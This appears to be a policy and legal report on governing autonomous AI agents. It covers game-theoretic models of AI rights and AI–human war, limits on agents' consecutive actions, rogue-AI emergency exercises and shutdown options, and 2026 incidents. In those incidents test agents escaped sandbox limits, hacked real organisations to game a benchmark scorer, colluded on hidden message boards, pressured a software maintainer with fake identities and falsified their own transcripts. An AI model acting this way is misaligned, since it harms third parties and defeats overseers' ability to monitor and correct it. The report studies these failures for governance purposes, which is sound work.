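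The numbers are schematic, but Salib and Goldstein explain how they ranked them. An AI company owns its systems and gains by replacing one that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The replaced system can no longer pursue any of its own goals. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect the worst outcome.

A right not to be shut down is a fragile remedy in this model. Suppose humans make the AIs work for them instead of destroying them, and the new right moves an amount x from humans to AIs. If the AIs obey, they get x and humans get 5,000 − x. The AIs will obey only if x is more than 1,000, which is what they would get by fighting. Humans will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone only if 5,000 − x is more than 3,000, so x must be less than 2,000. Salib and Goldstein choose 1,500, which meets both conditions. But if an unopposed attack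 were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving the AIs 1,000 would leave humans with 2,999, and no value of x would satisfy both sides. The AIs might also expect humans to withdraw the right later, since humans give something up every time they honour it.

Contracts differ because both sides gain. Suppose a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who pays 3. Each ends up with 3. Without courts, a party who takes the goods or the money and gives nothing in return gets 5, while the other gets 0, so neither will risk the trade. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a court that enforces the contract reduces the cheat's payoff to 2, which makes honest trade the better choice.

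A single trade is worth only 3, compared with 5,000 for an attack, but the parties can trade repeatedly, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 3 × 1,667 = 5,001. This raises the value of mutual peace from 3,000 to more than 5,000, which makes peace an equilibrium because a side that expects the other to keep the peace no longer gains by attacking.

War remains an equilibrium too, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and 0 by trading. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and call the new game a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate only if the other does. They therefore overstate the result when they say cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, since a dominant strategy is best whatever the other side does.

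How much trust peace requires is easy to work out. Let V be the total value of peaceful trade and q the probability that the other side will be peaceful. Trading is better than attacking when

q × V > q × 5,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000,

which simplifies to q > 1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000).

| Rounds of trade | Value of peace (V) | Trust needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
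| 4,000 | 12,000 | 12.5% |

At 1,667 rounds, peace is an equilibrium in theory but not in practice, because fear of a 1% chance of attack would be enough to start a war. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to go on much longer, which would make peace more stable. They also suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to attack. Humans would give up some profit by doing so, which would show that they meant to cooperate.

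But they also say that granting rights early is safe, because people would unite to override the rights if an AI did something terrible. This weakens the argument about trust, because the easier it is for humans to withdraw the rights, the less an AI can rely on them and the lower its estimate of q should be.

### What the peace result needs

The result also requires both sides to be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each round is worth a fraction d of the one before, endless trade is worth 3 ÷ (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If there is instead a 0.1% chance each round that something else, such as a change of government, will end trade for good, expected earnings are 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000,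 and no number of rounds will make peace worth more than attacking.

Another assumption is that an attacker forfeits its earlier profits. In the model, an attack at any point sets each side's total at the figure in the table, whatever it had already earned. In a smaller, three-round game in the article's appendix, cooperation earns each side 4 a round, or 12 in total, and an unopposed attack leaves the attacker with a total of 10. If an attacker could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds and add 10, it would have 18, and both sides would want to attack in the last round. Wars destroy wealth, but an attacker might keep much of its savings.

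Human work must also stay useful to AIs. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which they illustrate with a lawyer, Alice, who earns 1,000 dollars an hour. Doing her own tax return would take her half an hour and lose her 500 dollars in fees, so she pays an accountant 300 dollars to do it, even though the accountant takes twice as long. In the same way, an AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers. This works if the AI is short of something people do not need, such as specialised chips. If it is short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the energy and let people starve.

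The AIs must also be moderately powerful, since humans can control weaker ones and much stronger ones would have nothing to fear from a war. The model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another, although a single reckless company or hostile AI might be enough to start a conflict.

There is some evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, voters have many feelings about peace that a program may lack.

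### Cheating without ending the game

The example agent is too weak to threaten humanity, but it shows what contract rights need in order to work. It already makes contracts through its company, so the new rights would add little. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an attack ends all trade, but the model leaves out the agent's option to open another shop under another name after a deposit fraud and cheat the next buyers. If honest selling earned the agent 50 dollars a week, it would need 100 weeks to match one fraud of 5,000 dollars, and after the fraud it could still trade during those 100 weeks.

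A court can reduce the cheat's payoff only if it can identify the cheat and reach its money. Contract rights therefore depend on something like the A-corp, and Goldstein and Salib helped write both proposals.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous would face penalties based on how much the violation helped it gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. They would also deny AIs a right to copy themselves without oversight. The example agent would ignore both rules, and losing its rights would not matter to it if it never used them. An agent that wanted to build a business over many years would have more to lose, because it would value bank accounts and enforceable contracts. Legal rights could give that kind of agent a reason to stop hiding.

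### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement, to prevent human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. Osogami argues that single actions are harmless under normal conditions because developers can identify and exclude the harmful ones, but that nobody can be equally sure about a planned sequence of thousands or millions of actions.

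In its simplest form, the rule lets regulators raise the number of actions allowed in a sequence by one at a time. Suppose experience has shown that sequences of up to 99 actions are very low-risk. One more action changes little, so regulators treat sequences of 100 as low-risk and allow them. If experience then shows that these are very low-risk too, regulators can allow 101.

Existing rules often depend on how much computation went into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. But agents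 also gain ability from computation they do while running, for example by trying out many plans, and the training figure doesn't include that computation.

Osogami also considers measuring the computation an agent uses while running, but finds it impractical. An agent may reuse results that it or another agent stored earlier, and if it keeps learning, its training is hard to separate from its use. Actions are easier to count because the developer defines the possible actions in advance, the agent can observe which ones it takes, and nobody has to judge the state of the world around it.

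Regulators would find it hard to justify raising an agent's limit from 99 actions to 100. If n independent trials pass without a disaster, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a disaster in each trial is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the chance is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a disaster, and regulators would need new evidence each time they extended the limit. Even then, the trials would be weak evidence about an agent that was waiting to cause harm. Osogami warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a set date after its deployment. His warning concerns safety testing, but it applies equally to a limit that regulators raise because of good behaviour.

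A limit on how many actions an agent may take between approvals can be exceeded by running copies of the agent, unless the limit covers all the copies together. If each copy may take 100 actions, 20 copies can take 2,000. Osogami objects to measuring running computation partly for a similar reason, since several parties could run the same agent at once, perhaps without knowing about each other.

The deposit fraud needs few actions. The agent posts an advertisement, answers some messages, collects the payments and moves the money. A limit on actions low enough to interrupt this would also interrupt an honest shop. The founder could also alter or remove the counter, because the example agent runs on a server the founder rented. The server company can see how much computing its customer uses but may be unable to tell which of the agent's operations count as actions.

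Osogami answers doubts about coverage by arguing that the rule applies regardless of how an agent was built and requires little knowledge of the agent's surroundings. That makes the rule broad, but someone still has to enforce it. A payment firm could enforce part of it by requiring a human's approval after, say, every tenth payment. This might stop an agent that had gone wrong without its owner noticing, though a dishonest owner would approve the payments.

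### When the developer will not cooperate

The four proposals work best when the developer or the person running the agent wants to comply. They differ in what still works when that person is hostile, unknown or abroad.

| Proposal | Cooperative developer or founder | Hostile or unknown | Abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | The agent declines the fraud | The founder uses a model that doesn't refuse | Customers such as governments can insist on it |
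| A-corp | The buyers can sue a named owner | Server and payment firms may turn the agent away | Works if the agent needs a market that requires a certificate |
| Private-law rights | Honest trade becomes safer and more valuable | Little effect on an agent that can cheat and start again | Depends on foreign courts |
| Limit on acting alone | A person may notice the fraud at a check | The founder removes the counter | Only firms that serve the agent could enforce it |

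The A-corp holds up best against a hostile founder because it can make other people responsible for checking. A server company has an address, assets and a business to lose, so a fine can deter it even though the same fine could not deter the example agent. The same approach could strengthen law-following AI if server companies agreed to run only models that had passed a test. But they would have to inspect what their customers were running, which honest customers might not accept. Companies in countries without such a rule could also host the agents that everyone else refused.

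A reform that fails against the worst case may still be worth adopting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents commit 1,000 deposit frauds a year. In 900 of these cases, the founder used an ordinary commercial model and never wanted a fraud. In the other 100, a hidden founder used a model stripped of its restraints. If law-following design prevented 80% of the first group, it would prevent 720 frauds, though all 100 of the hidden founders' frauds would still happen. Even if the founders in 50 of the 900 cases switched to stripped models because refusals cost them money, the reform would prevent 80% of the remaining 850, or 680 frauds.

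Counting cases this way makes sense when each one costs about $5,000, but much less sense for the disasters that concern Osogami and Salib and Goldstein, where one agent that slipped through could do more harm than all the others combined.

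## Could governments stop an agent that is already loose?

Lawsuits and prosecutions begin after the harm, and most of the proposed reforms try to prevent it. An official who learns that an agent is already spreading needs to know what is happening, where the agent is running and what the law allows. Researchers have studied this situation by writing a scenario about a rogue AI and then either working through the government's options on paper or asking people to play the officials. The agents in these scenarios are far more dangerous than the example agent, and the researchers are testing institutions instead of a statute.

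### Two imagined emergencies

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote three hypothetical scenarios for the United States, one of them about loss of control, and asked how the federal government could detect and respond to each.

The loss-of-control scenario begins at a company whose previous AI system made research two or three times faster. Early estimates suggest that its new system makes research ten times faster. Tests show that the new system can almost reliably deceive its overseers. The safety team asks for a pause, but company leaders refuse because a less careful rival might catch up. Within a few days to a few months, the system far surpasses the best human scientists. It wins the executives' trust, obtains more computing power and eventually attempts a takeover.

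The scenario rests on five assumptions, including that AI systems could greatly speed up AI research and that developers may be unable to control their systems' goals. Wasil and colleagues say that many leading researchers find these assumptions plausible, but they do not estimate how likely the assumptions are. They call their takeover story "quite unlikely".

The main findings apply even without a takeover, because the weaknesses they identify would also delay the response to a much less capable agent. Under the executive order then in force, developers had to report the results of safety tests, but not dangerous abilities they noticed in some other way. A government employee who received a warning might not know whom to pass it to, and a senior official might not understand why an AI that does AI research is a security matter.

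But Wasil and colleagues say little about an agent that has already escaped. They think the best time to intervene is before the rapid acceleration, so in the first 48 hours they would have the government halt development, secure the model's parameters and call a meeting of experts.

An exercise by the research organisation RAND starts when the agents are already loose. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four two-hour runs of the exercise, beginning in spring 2025. In each run, a different group played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future.

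In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take control of factories. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

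Of the 50 participants across the four groups, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. A view that came up in all four runs may therefore not be one that most officials would share.

### Recognising the cause

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack.

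| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and act first to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so participants looked for "no-regret" measures that would be worth taking whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. The term is slightly misleading, because isolating a data centre that turns out to be clean still cuts off its customers.

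The right response also depends on whether the AI is undermining human control intentionally. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which it is, from accidental ones, such as many systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic measures prepared in advance, like the rules that halt trading on a stock market. An adversary can adapt, so he recommends a planned series of escalating measures against it. His scheme has three levels of severity.

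| Severity | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, confinement of the software, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks |
| 2 | Shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

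Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework and says the response should still function if they work poorly. This is hard to accept, because an official has to know whether the system is adapting on purpose before choosing between the framework's two columns. RAND's participants asked for this ability, to tell an accident from an intentional attack. The problem is smaller at level 0, where both columns involve confining the affected systems, so an official could start by confining them and gather evidence.

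Someone also has to decide that there is an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes the same difficulty in a scenario with no rogue agent, in which criminals use a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. Participants in all three sessions debated when such attacks go from a routine problem to a national crisis.

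The example agent would be even harder to notice. Each victim would report what looked like an ordinary fraud, perhaps to a different police force. If nobody compared the reports, the authorities might never learn that a single agent had committed all the frauds, let alone that it was an AI.

### Finding every copy

Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). AI companies are trying several layers of defence, and OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

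A developer can install such a system on its own computers, but that would not stop the example agent, which runs an open-weight model on rented servers. A similar problem arose in the second turn of RAND's European exercises, when an open-weight competitor appeared that was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safety restrictions. The participants lost the leverage they had held in the first turn.

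Even after finding the agent, the authorities have to remove all of it. Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment and neutralisation. Containment cuts the system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and power. Neutralisation eliminates the threat before anyone lifts those restrictions. A hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again later.

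Some invented numbers show why partial success may achieve so little. Suppose the example agent has 20 copies, the police remove 18 of them, and the remaining copies double in number every week. The agent is back to 20 copies after t weeks, where

2 × 2^t = 20, so t = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3.

Removing 18 of 20 copies, or 90%, gains the police just over three weeks. Removing 19 gains them only one more week, because halving the number of survivors delays the recovery by one doubling. The delay helps only if the authorities use it to change something else, for instance by persuading server companies to check new customers more carefully.

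The police would need those companies' help anyway. Participants in the RAND exercise noted that most AI experts work in the private sector, and that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks to understand what the agents were doing.

### Who can order a shutdown?

In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether they could switch off only some of them. Private companies make and operate most of these systems, and many of the robots may be imported, so the government would also have to work with foreign manufacturers.

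Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into such products. Two groups discussed how these switches would affect security and civil rights. If officials can stop every delivery robot in a city remotely, a hacker or the rogue agent might be able to do it too. A switch that somebody has to press by hand is safer, but much slower to use on 10,000 robots.

Written plans can easily skip the question of legal authority. Wasil and colleagues recommend halting the dangerous system's development immediately, but in their account of the first 48 hours they don't name a law that would let the government do so. An exercise could test this by including a lawyer who asks, for every order, which statute permits it, who has to sign it and whether a court could suspend it. The answers might differ greatly between the two kinds of agent. A power reserved for national emergencies would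 probably not cover the example agent's frauds, while an ordinary search warrant for one server would be far too slow against agents that were taking over factories.

Officials may also be reluctant to use a power they have. In RAND's European scenario, the government had publicly funded and supported FlowGPT's developer, so it could not act against the company without admitting its own failure.

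Governments have begun to prepare. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists measures such as mandatory reporting of serious incidents and updates to national risk registers and incident-response plans. Reports and registers help a government notice a problem, but they do not authorise anyone to switch off a data centre. In the United States, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lieu, calls for a way to shut such systems down, but it is only a proposal.

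China can build on its general Emergency Response Law, which covers four phases, from prevention and early warning to rescue and reconstruction, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, but much of the technical work remains. With a general law, officials don't have to wait for new legislation in a crisis, but they still have to decide that an AI incident counts as an emergency under it.

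### When the remedy does more damage

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines the most drastic options. Vermeer assumes a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and the continuity of the American government. He considers only measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global reach.

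One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Buildings and modern designs protect many computers from the pulse, so its effect on the AI is highly uncertain, but the damage to power grids could be enormous. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and retaliate.

The second option is to shut down the internet. It has so many alternative routes that Vermeer thinks nobody could disconnect all of it in time. A partial shutdown would disrupt essential services and might slow the AI's spread, but it would not remove the AI from the computers it already controlled. People would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

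The third option is to release other AI programs, either to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or to find and delete it. Vermeer considers this more promising but highly speculative. A program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might also be hard to control.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, so prevention is essential, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. He acknowledges that these conclusions apply to a narrow case. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. Even if he is right to be pessimistic about a government acting alone against a worldwide AI, police might still be able to remove a few dozen copies from rented servers. His assumptions also make success difficult from the start, because one can imagine a sufficiently clever AI getting round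 almost any measure.

Smaller shutdowns involve a trade-off that officials can analyse more easily. A shutdown is worth its cost, in expected money, when

p × s × L > C,

where p is the chance that the agent is in the data centre, s is the chance that the shutdown works if it is, L is the loss that a successful shutdown prevents, and C is the cost of the shutdown. Suppose that L is 200 million dollars, s is 50% and C is 50 million dollars. The shutdown is worthwhile only if p is above 50%. If hospitals and other customers have good backups, so that C falls to 10 million dollars, it is worthwhile once p exceeds 10%.

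This supports Gruetzemacher's argument for resilience, by which he means preparing society to withstand both the AI and the measures against it. He expects officials to authorise a shutdown more readily if they know the damage will be manageable. In the example, backups also let them act on much weaker evidence about where the agent is. But they will then make more mistakes. If they act whenever p is about 10%, roughly nine out of ten shutdowns will hit a data centre that does not contain the agent.

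Gruetzemacher also thinks resilience could deter a hostile AI by making a takeover less certain to succeed. That depends on whether the AI would weigh its chances of success, and the same uncertainty applies to fines. Backups would protect hospitals even if the AI were not deterred.

### Help from other countries

The example agent can rent servers in several countries, and a police force usually has no power over servers abroad. If a foreign government takes eight weeks to answer a request for help, an agent that recovers in 3.3 weeks will have replaced its lost copies long before the answer arrives. Faster cooperation would help against such an agent and also against ordinary fraud.

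In the second turn of the RAND exercise, all four groups considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They wanted to set up a private channel to the Chinese government before any crisis, for discussing rogue AI. One group added that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need a means of communication it could still trust.

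The first turn shows why timing matters. If the president follows advice to prepare for war with China, and the government learns a week later that AI agents were responsible for the attack, it has to ask for help from a country it has just threatened. This is one of the exercise's strongest results because it depends very little on the agents' abilities. The problem arises whenever officials are unsure who attacked them and each plausible answer would require them to treat the same country differently.

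### What a tabletop exercise can test

An exercise is useful for revealing that two departments each expect the other to act, or that nobody has the phone number of the company that runs an important network. These facts about people and institutions come from the participants, so an exercise can reveal them even if the scenario is unrealistic.

An exercise of this kind cannot show how likely a rogue AI is. Smith and colleagues chose a scenario about loss of control because the harm could be very large. They acknowledged that it was unclear how the risk might appear. The players blamed AI agents in the second turn because the briefing told them to.

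The scenario's writers also decided how the agents behaved. They had prepared the second turn in advance, so the agents could not adapt to a clever decision by the participants. This matters most for adversarial incidents, where the opponent's ability to adapt is supposed to be the main difficulty. A specialist playing the agent could react to the participants, but would still be guessing what an AI would do.

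The fact that participants asked for these measures doesn't show that the measures would work. Smith and colleagues plan to test this by rerunning the exercise, perhaps giving participants a way to identify the attacker quickly or better-protected infrastructure. This is the same method as changing one component of the example agent at a time. If participants who know the attacker's identity still recommend incompatible responses, identifying the attacker was not the main problem.

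Preparing for one scenario can also leave a government unready for a different one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* criticises earlier work for concentrating on single threats or hand-picked scenarios, and recommends identifying the abilities a government would need across many scenarios. For example, an up-to-date list of contacts at server companies would help against both the deposit fraud and the attack on Los Angeles, while a nuclear pulse would be relevant only in the most extreme case.

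*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes criteria for assessing how ready governments are, including whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements for working together, and whether the government has held an exercise involving AI since 2024. A government can meet the first two by writing documents. An exercise can test whether the officials named in those documents know what to do, but only if the organisers allow them to fail.

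## How do the hypotheticals compare with what real agents have done?

The players in RAND's exercise learned from a briefing that AI agents had carried out the attack. In the summer of 2026, several real organisations had to work this out for themselves after agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into other people's computer systems, or tried to, without anyone intending it. These incidents show which components of the worst-case agent have appeared in practice and whether the law ran into the problems predicted in the hypotheticals.

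### Four sets of incidents

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, and intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions, broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, although no human had directed them to. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

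METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, to get a better test score. Of the 898 problems in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents had found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems, but they expected the scoring program to detect it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check for this kind of cheating.

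OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because Anthropic and the firm that supplied the tests had misunderstood each other about the connection. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data, and continued its attack after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

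On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst of these actions, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. When the project's maintainer hesitated, the agent used invented identities to press for approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

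The Australian incident happened earlier but became public last. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

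Of the successful breaches, this one did the least damage, but it is the most informative about the example agent because the task had nothing to do with hacking. The other agents were doing exercises that required them to break into something. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the choice of a goal, which the user keeps, from the choice of method, which the user hands to the agent. In the Medicare case, somebody chose a lawful goal and the agent chose an unauthorised method. Similarly, the example agent's founder chose a lawful goal and the agent chose deposit fraud as the method.

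### Which components appeared?

| Component of the example agent | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad profit goal | No, a hacking problem | No, a hacking problem | No, a hacking problem | No, a research question |
| Its own money | None reported | One agent tried to get some and failed | None reported | None reported |
| A company | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
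| Hired people | None reported | None reported | None reported, but an agent put pressure on a real person | None reported |
| Copies on rented servers | None reported, but hundreds of agents cooperated | None | None reported, but agents reused each other's accounts | None reported |

Most of the example agent is missing. What the incidents do contain is unauthorised action, and in two of them cooperation between agents.

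Mythos 5 looked for a free phone number to open an online account, found none, and tried several ways to get money for one, all of which failed. A wallet with a few dollars in it would have removed the obstacle, which supports treating money as a separate component. The episode also suggests that in April to July 2026 an agent could compromise a security company's systems and still be unable to get enough money for a phone number.

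AISI's agent came closest to using people. It tried to get the maintainer to unknowingly do something harmful, as Krook's criminal planner does with taskers, though it didn't hire the maintainer. The attempt failed, but that is weak evidence that couriers would be equally hard to fool, because the maintainer's job included checking the code and nobody expects a courier to check a sealed box.

Real agents cooperated more extensively than the hypotheticals had assumed. The example agent creates its helpers by copying itself onto servers that it pays for, whereas OpenAI's agents started with different tasks and found each other. METR describes agents that took on jobs from others, and some that risked failing their own task to get information for the group. This complicates the question Arbel and colleagues explored with their twins, which is whom to penalise. If an agent will accept a worse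 result for itself so that others do better, a penalty that falls on it alone may not discourage it. But many agents did not go along with the group. OpenAI quotes several that declined to take part because the activity was plainly unethical, and a few that tried to stop the transfer of private data.

None of these agents was independent for long. All of them were at Level 1 in Qu and colleagues' scheme, meaning that they ran on a sponsor's computers, and the organisation that ran them could end the process once it noticed what they were doing. OpenAI's agents set up their second unauthorised message board on 8 July, but the alert that exposed them came on 19 July. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of its alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

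The incidents also call for changing one of the example agent's grades. Its tendency to commit fraud was rated no higher than "extrapolated" because the available cases showed people misusing language models. There is now direct evidence that an agent with a harmless goal may break into a system to reach it. But nobody has yet reported an agent that began by selling honestly and turned to fraud because it paid better, so that narrower claim is still an extrapolation.

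### How good is the evidence?

The rates differ widely. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while AISI's 10 out of 122 is about one in 12. Nine of AISI's ten came from Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs) and one from GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its 35 runs).

These numbers can't be compared directly. Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI also counted attempts. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing.

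OpenAI reports that adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT can reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If an agent did this in 5% of test runs, to use an invented figure, a hundredfold reduction would bring the rate down to 0.05%, or 500 runs in every million. The true rate for ordinary customers should be much lower, because they rarely ask for anything like ExploitGym. The example agent, however, runs an open-weight model on a rented server, and its founder has no reason to add a company's safeguards, so these artificial tests are a better guide to its behavior than to that of ordinary products.

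Most of the evidence comes from the organisations whose agents caused the trouble. METR's report is the main exception, though METR acknowledges its limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had to rely on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR also says that its awareness that companies might stop inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events up to 13 July. The evidence about the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems therefore comes from OpenAI and its advisers.

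According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents beyond these four sets across all the major AI companies, and wants the companies to log them systematically.

### Did the responsibility gap appear?

The hypothetical deposit fraud leaves the buyers with nobody to sue, because the founder is hidden and the money is out of reach. Neither problem arose in the real incidents. A known organisation ran the agent in every case, and OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to pay damages. Reed and colleagues worry that responsibility for an AI system is spread along a chain of developers, integrators and users, none of whom sees the whole. In the OpenAI incidents, one company filled all these roles.

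AISI's tests are closer to what Reed and colleagues describe. Anthropic trained the model, and a government body ran it with some safety filters disabled. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code and a user of the project had suffered a loss, the two organisations could each have blamed the other. Anthropic's own incidents also involved a second firm. Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes as though it alone were responsible. That is a good attitude for a safety review, but it doesn't settle how a court would divide the blame.

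The victims often did not know whom to blame, or even that anything had happened. Hugging Face's first announcement did not identify OpenAI as the source, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a hearing that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not sent an email. In an earlier incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026).

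This weakens the deterrent even for a wealthy defendant. A fine deters when p × F > G, and p, the chance of having to pay, depends partly on whether somebody finds out. If victims discover one incident in five by themselves, and a court would order payment in half of those, p is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, however much money the company has. In the hypotheticals, p was expected to be low because a founder would hide, whereas in 2026 it could have been low because only the developer had the records.

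Fault also looks different here than in the hypotheticals. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A lack of intent fits one part of Nerantzi and Sartor's definition of a "hard AI crime", but they also require that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the act, and OpenAI's position is weaker on that point. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not appreciate what this meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

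If a court agreed, this would be an ordinary case of carelessness by an identifiable company, which negligence law already covers. A criminal charge that requires intent or knowledge would still be difficult, because a person can be careless without a guilty mind. Human staff would need to have known what the agents were doing at the time.

One OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". No human read this in time, because OpenAI's automatic monitoring of such reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was in the position of the hypothetical founder who never opens the logs, and Mukherjee and Chang would count the unread warnings against it.

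METR found that the agents researched ways to falsify their own transcripts and did falsify parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the falsification METR saw was small, but a court that relied on an agent's logs to establish fault would still need some way to check them against records the agent could not alter.

### How Australia responded

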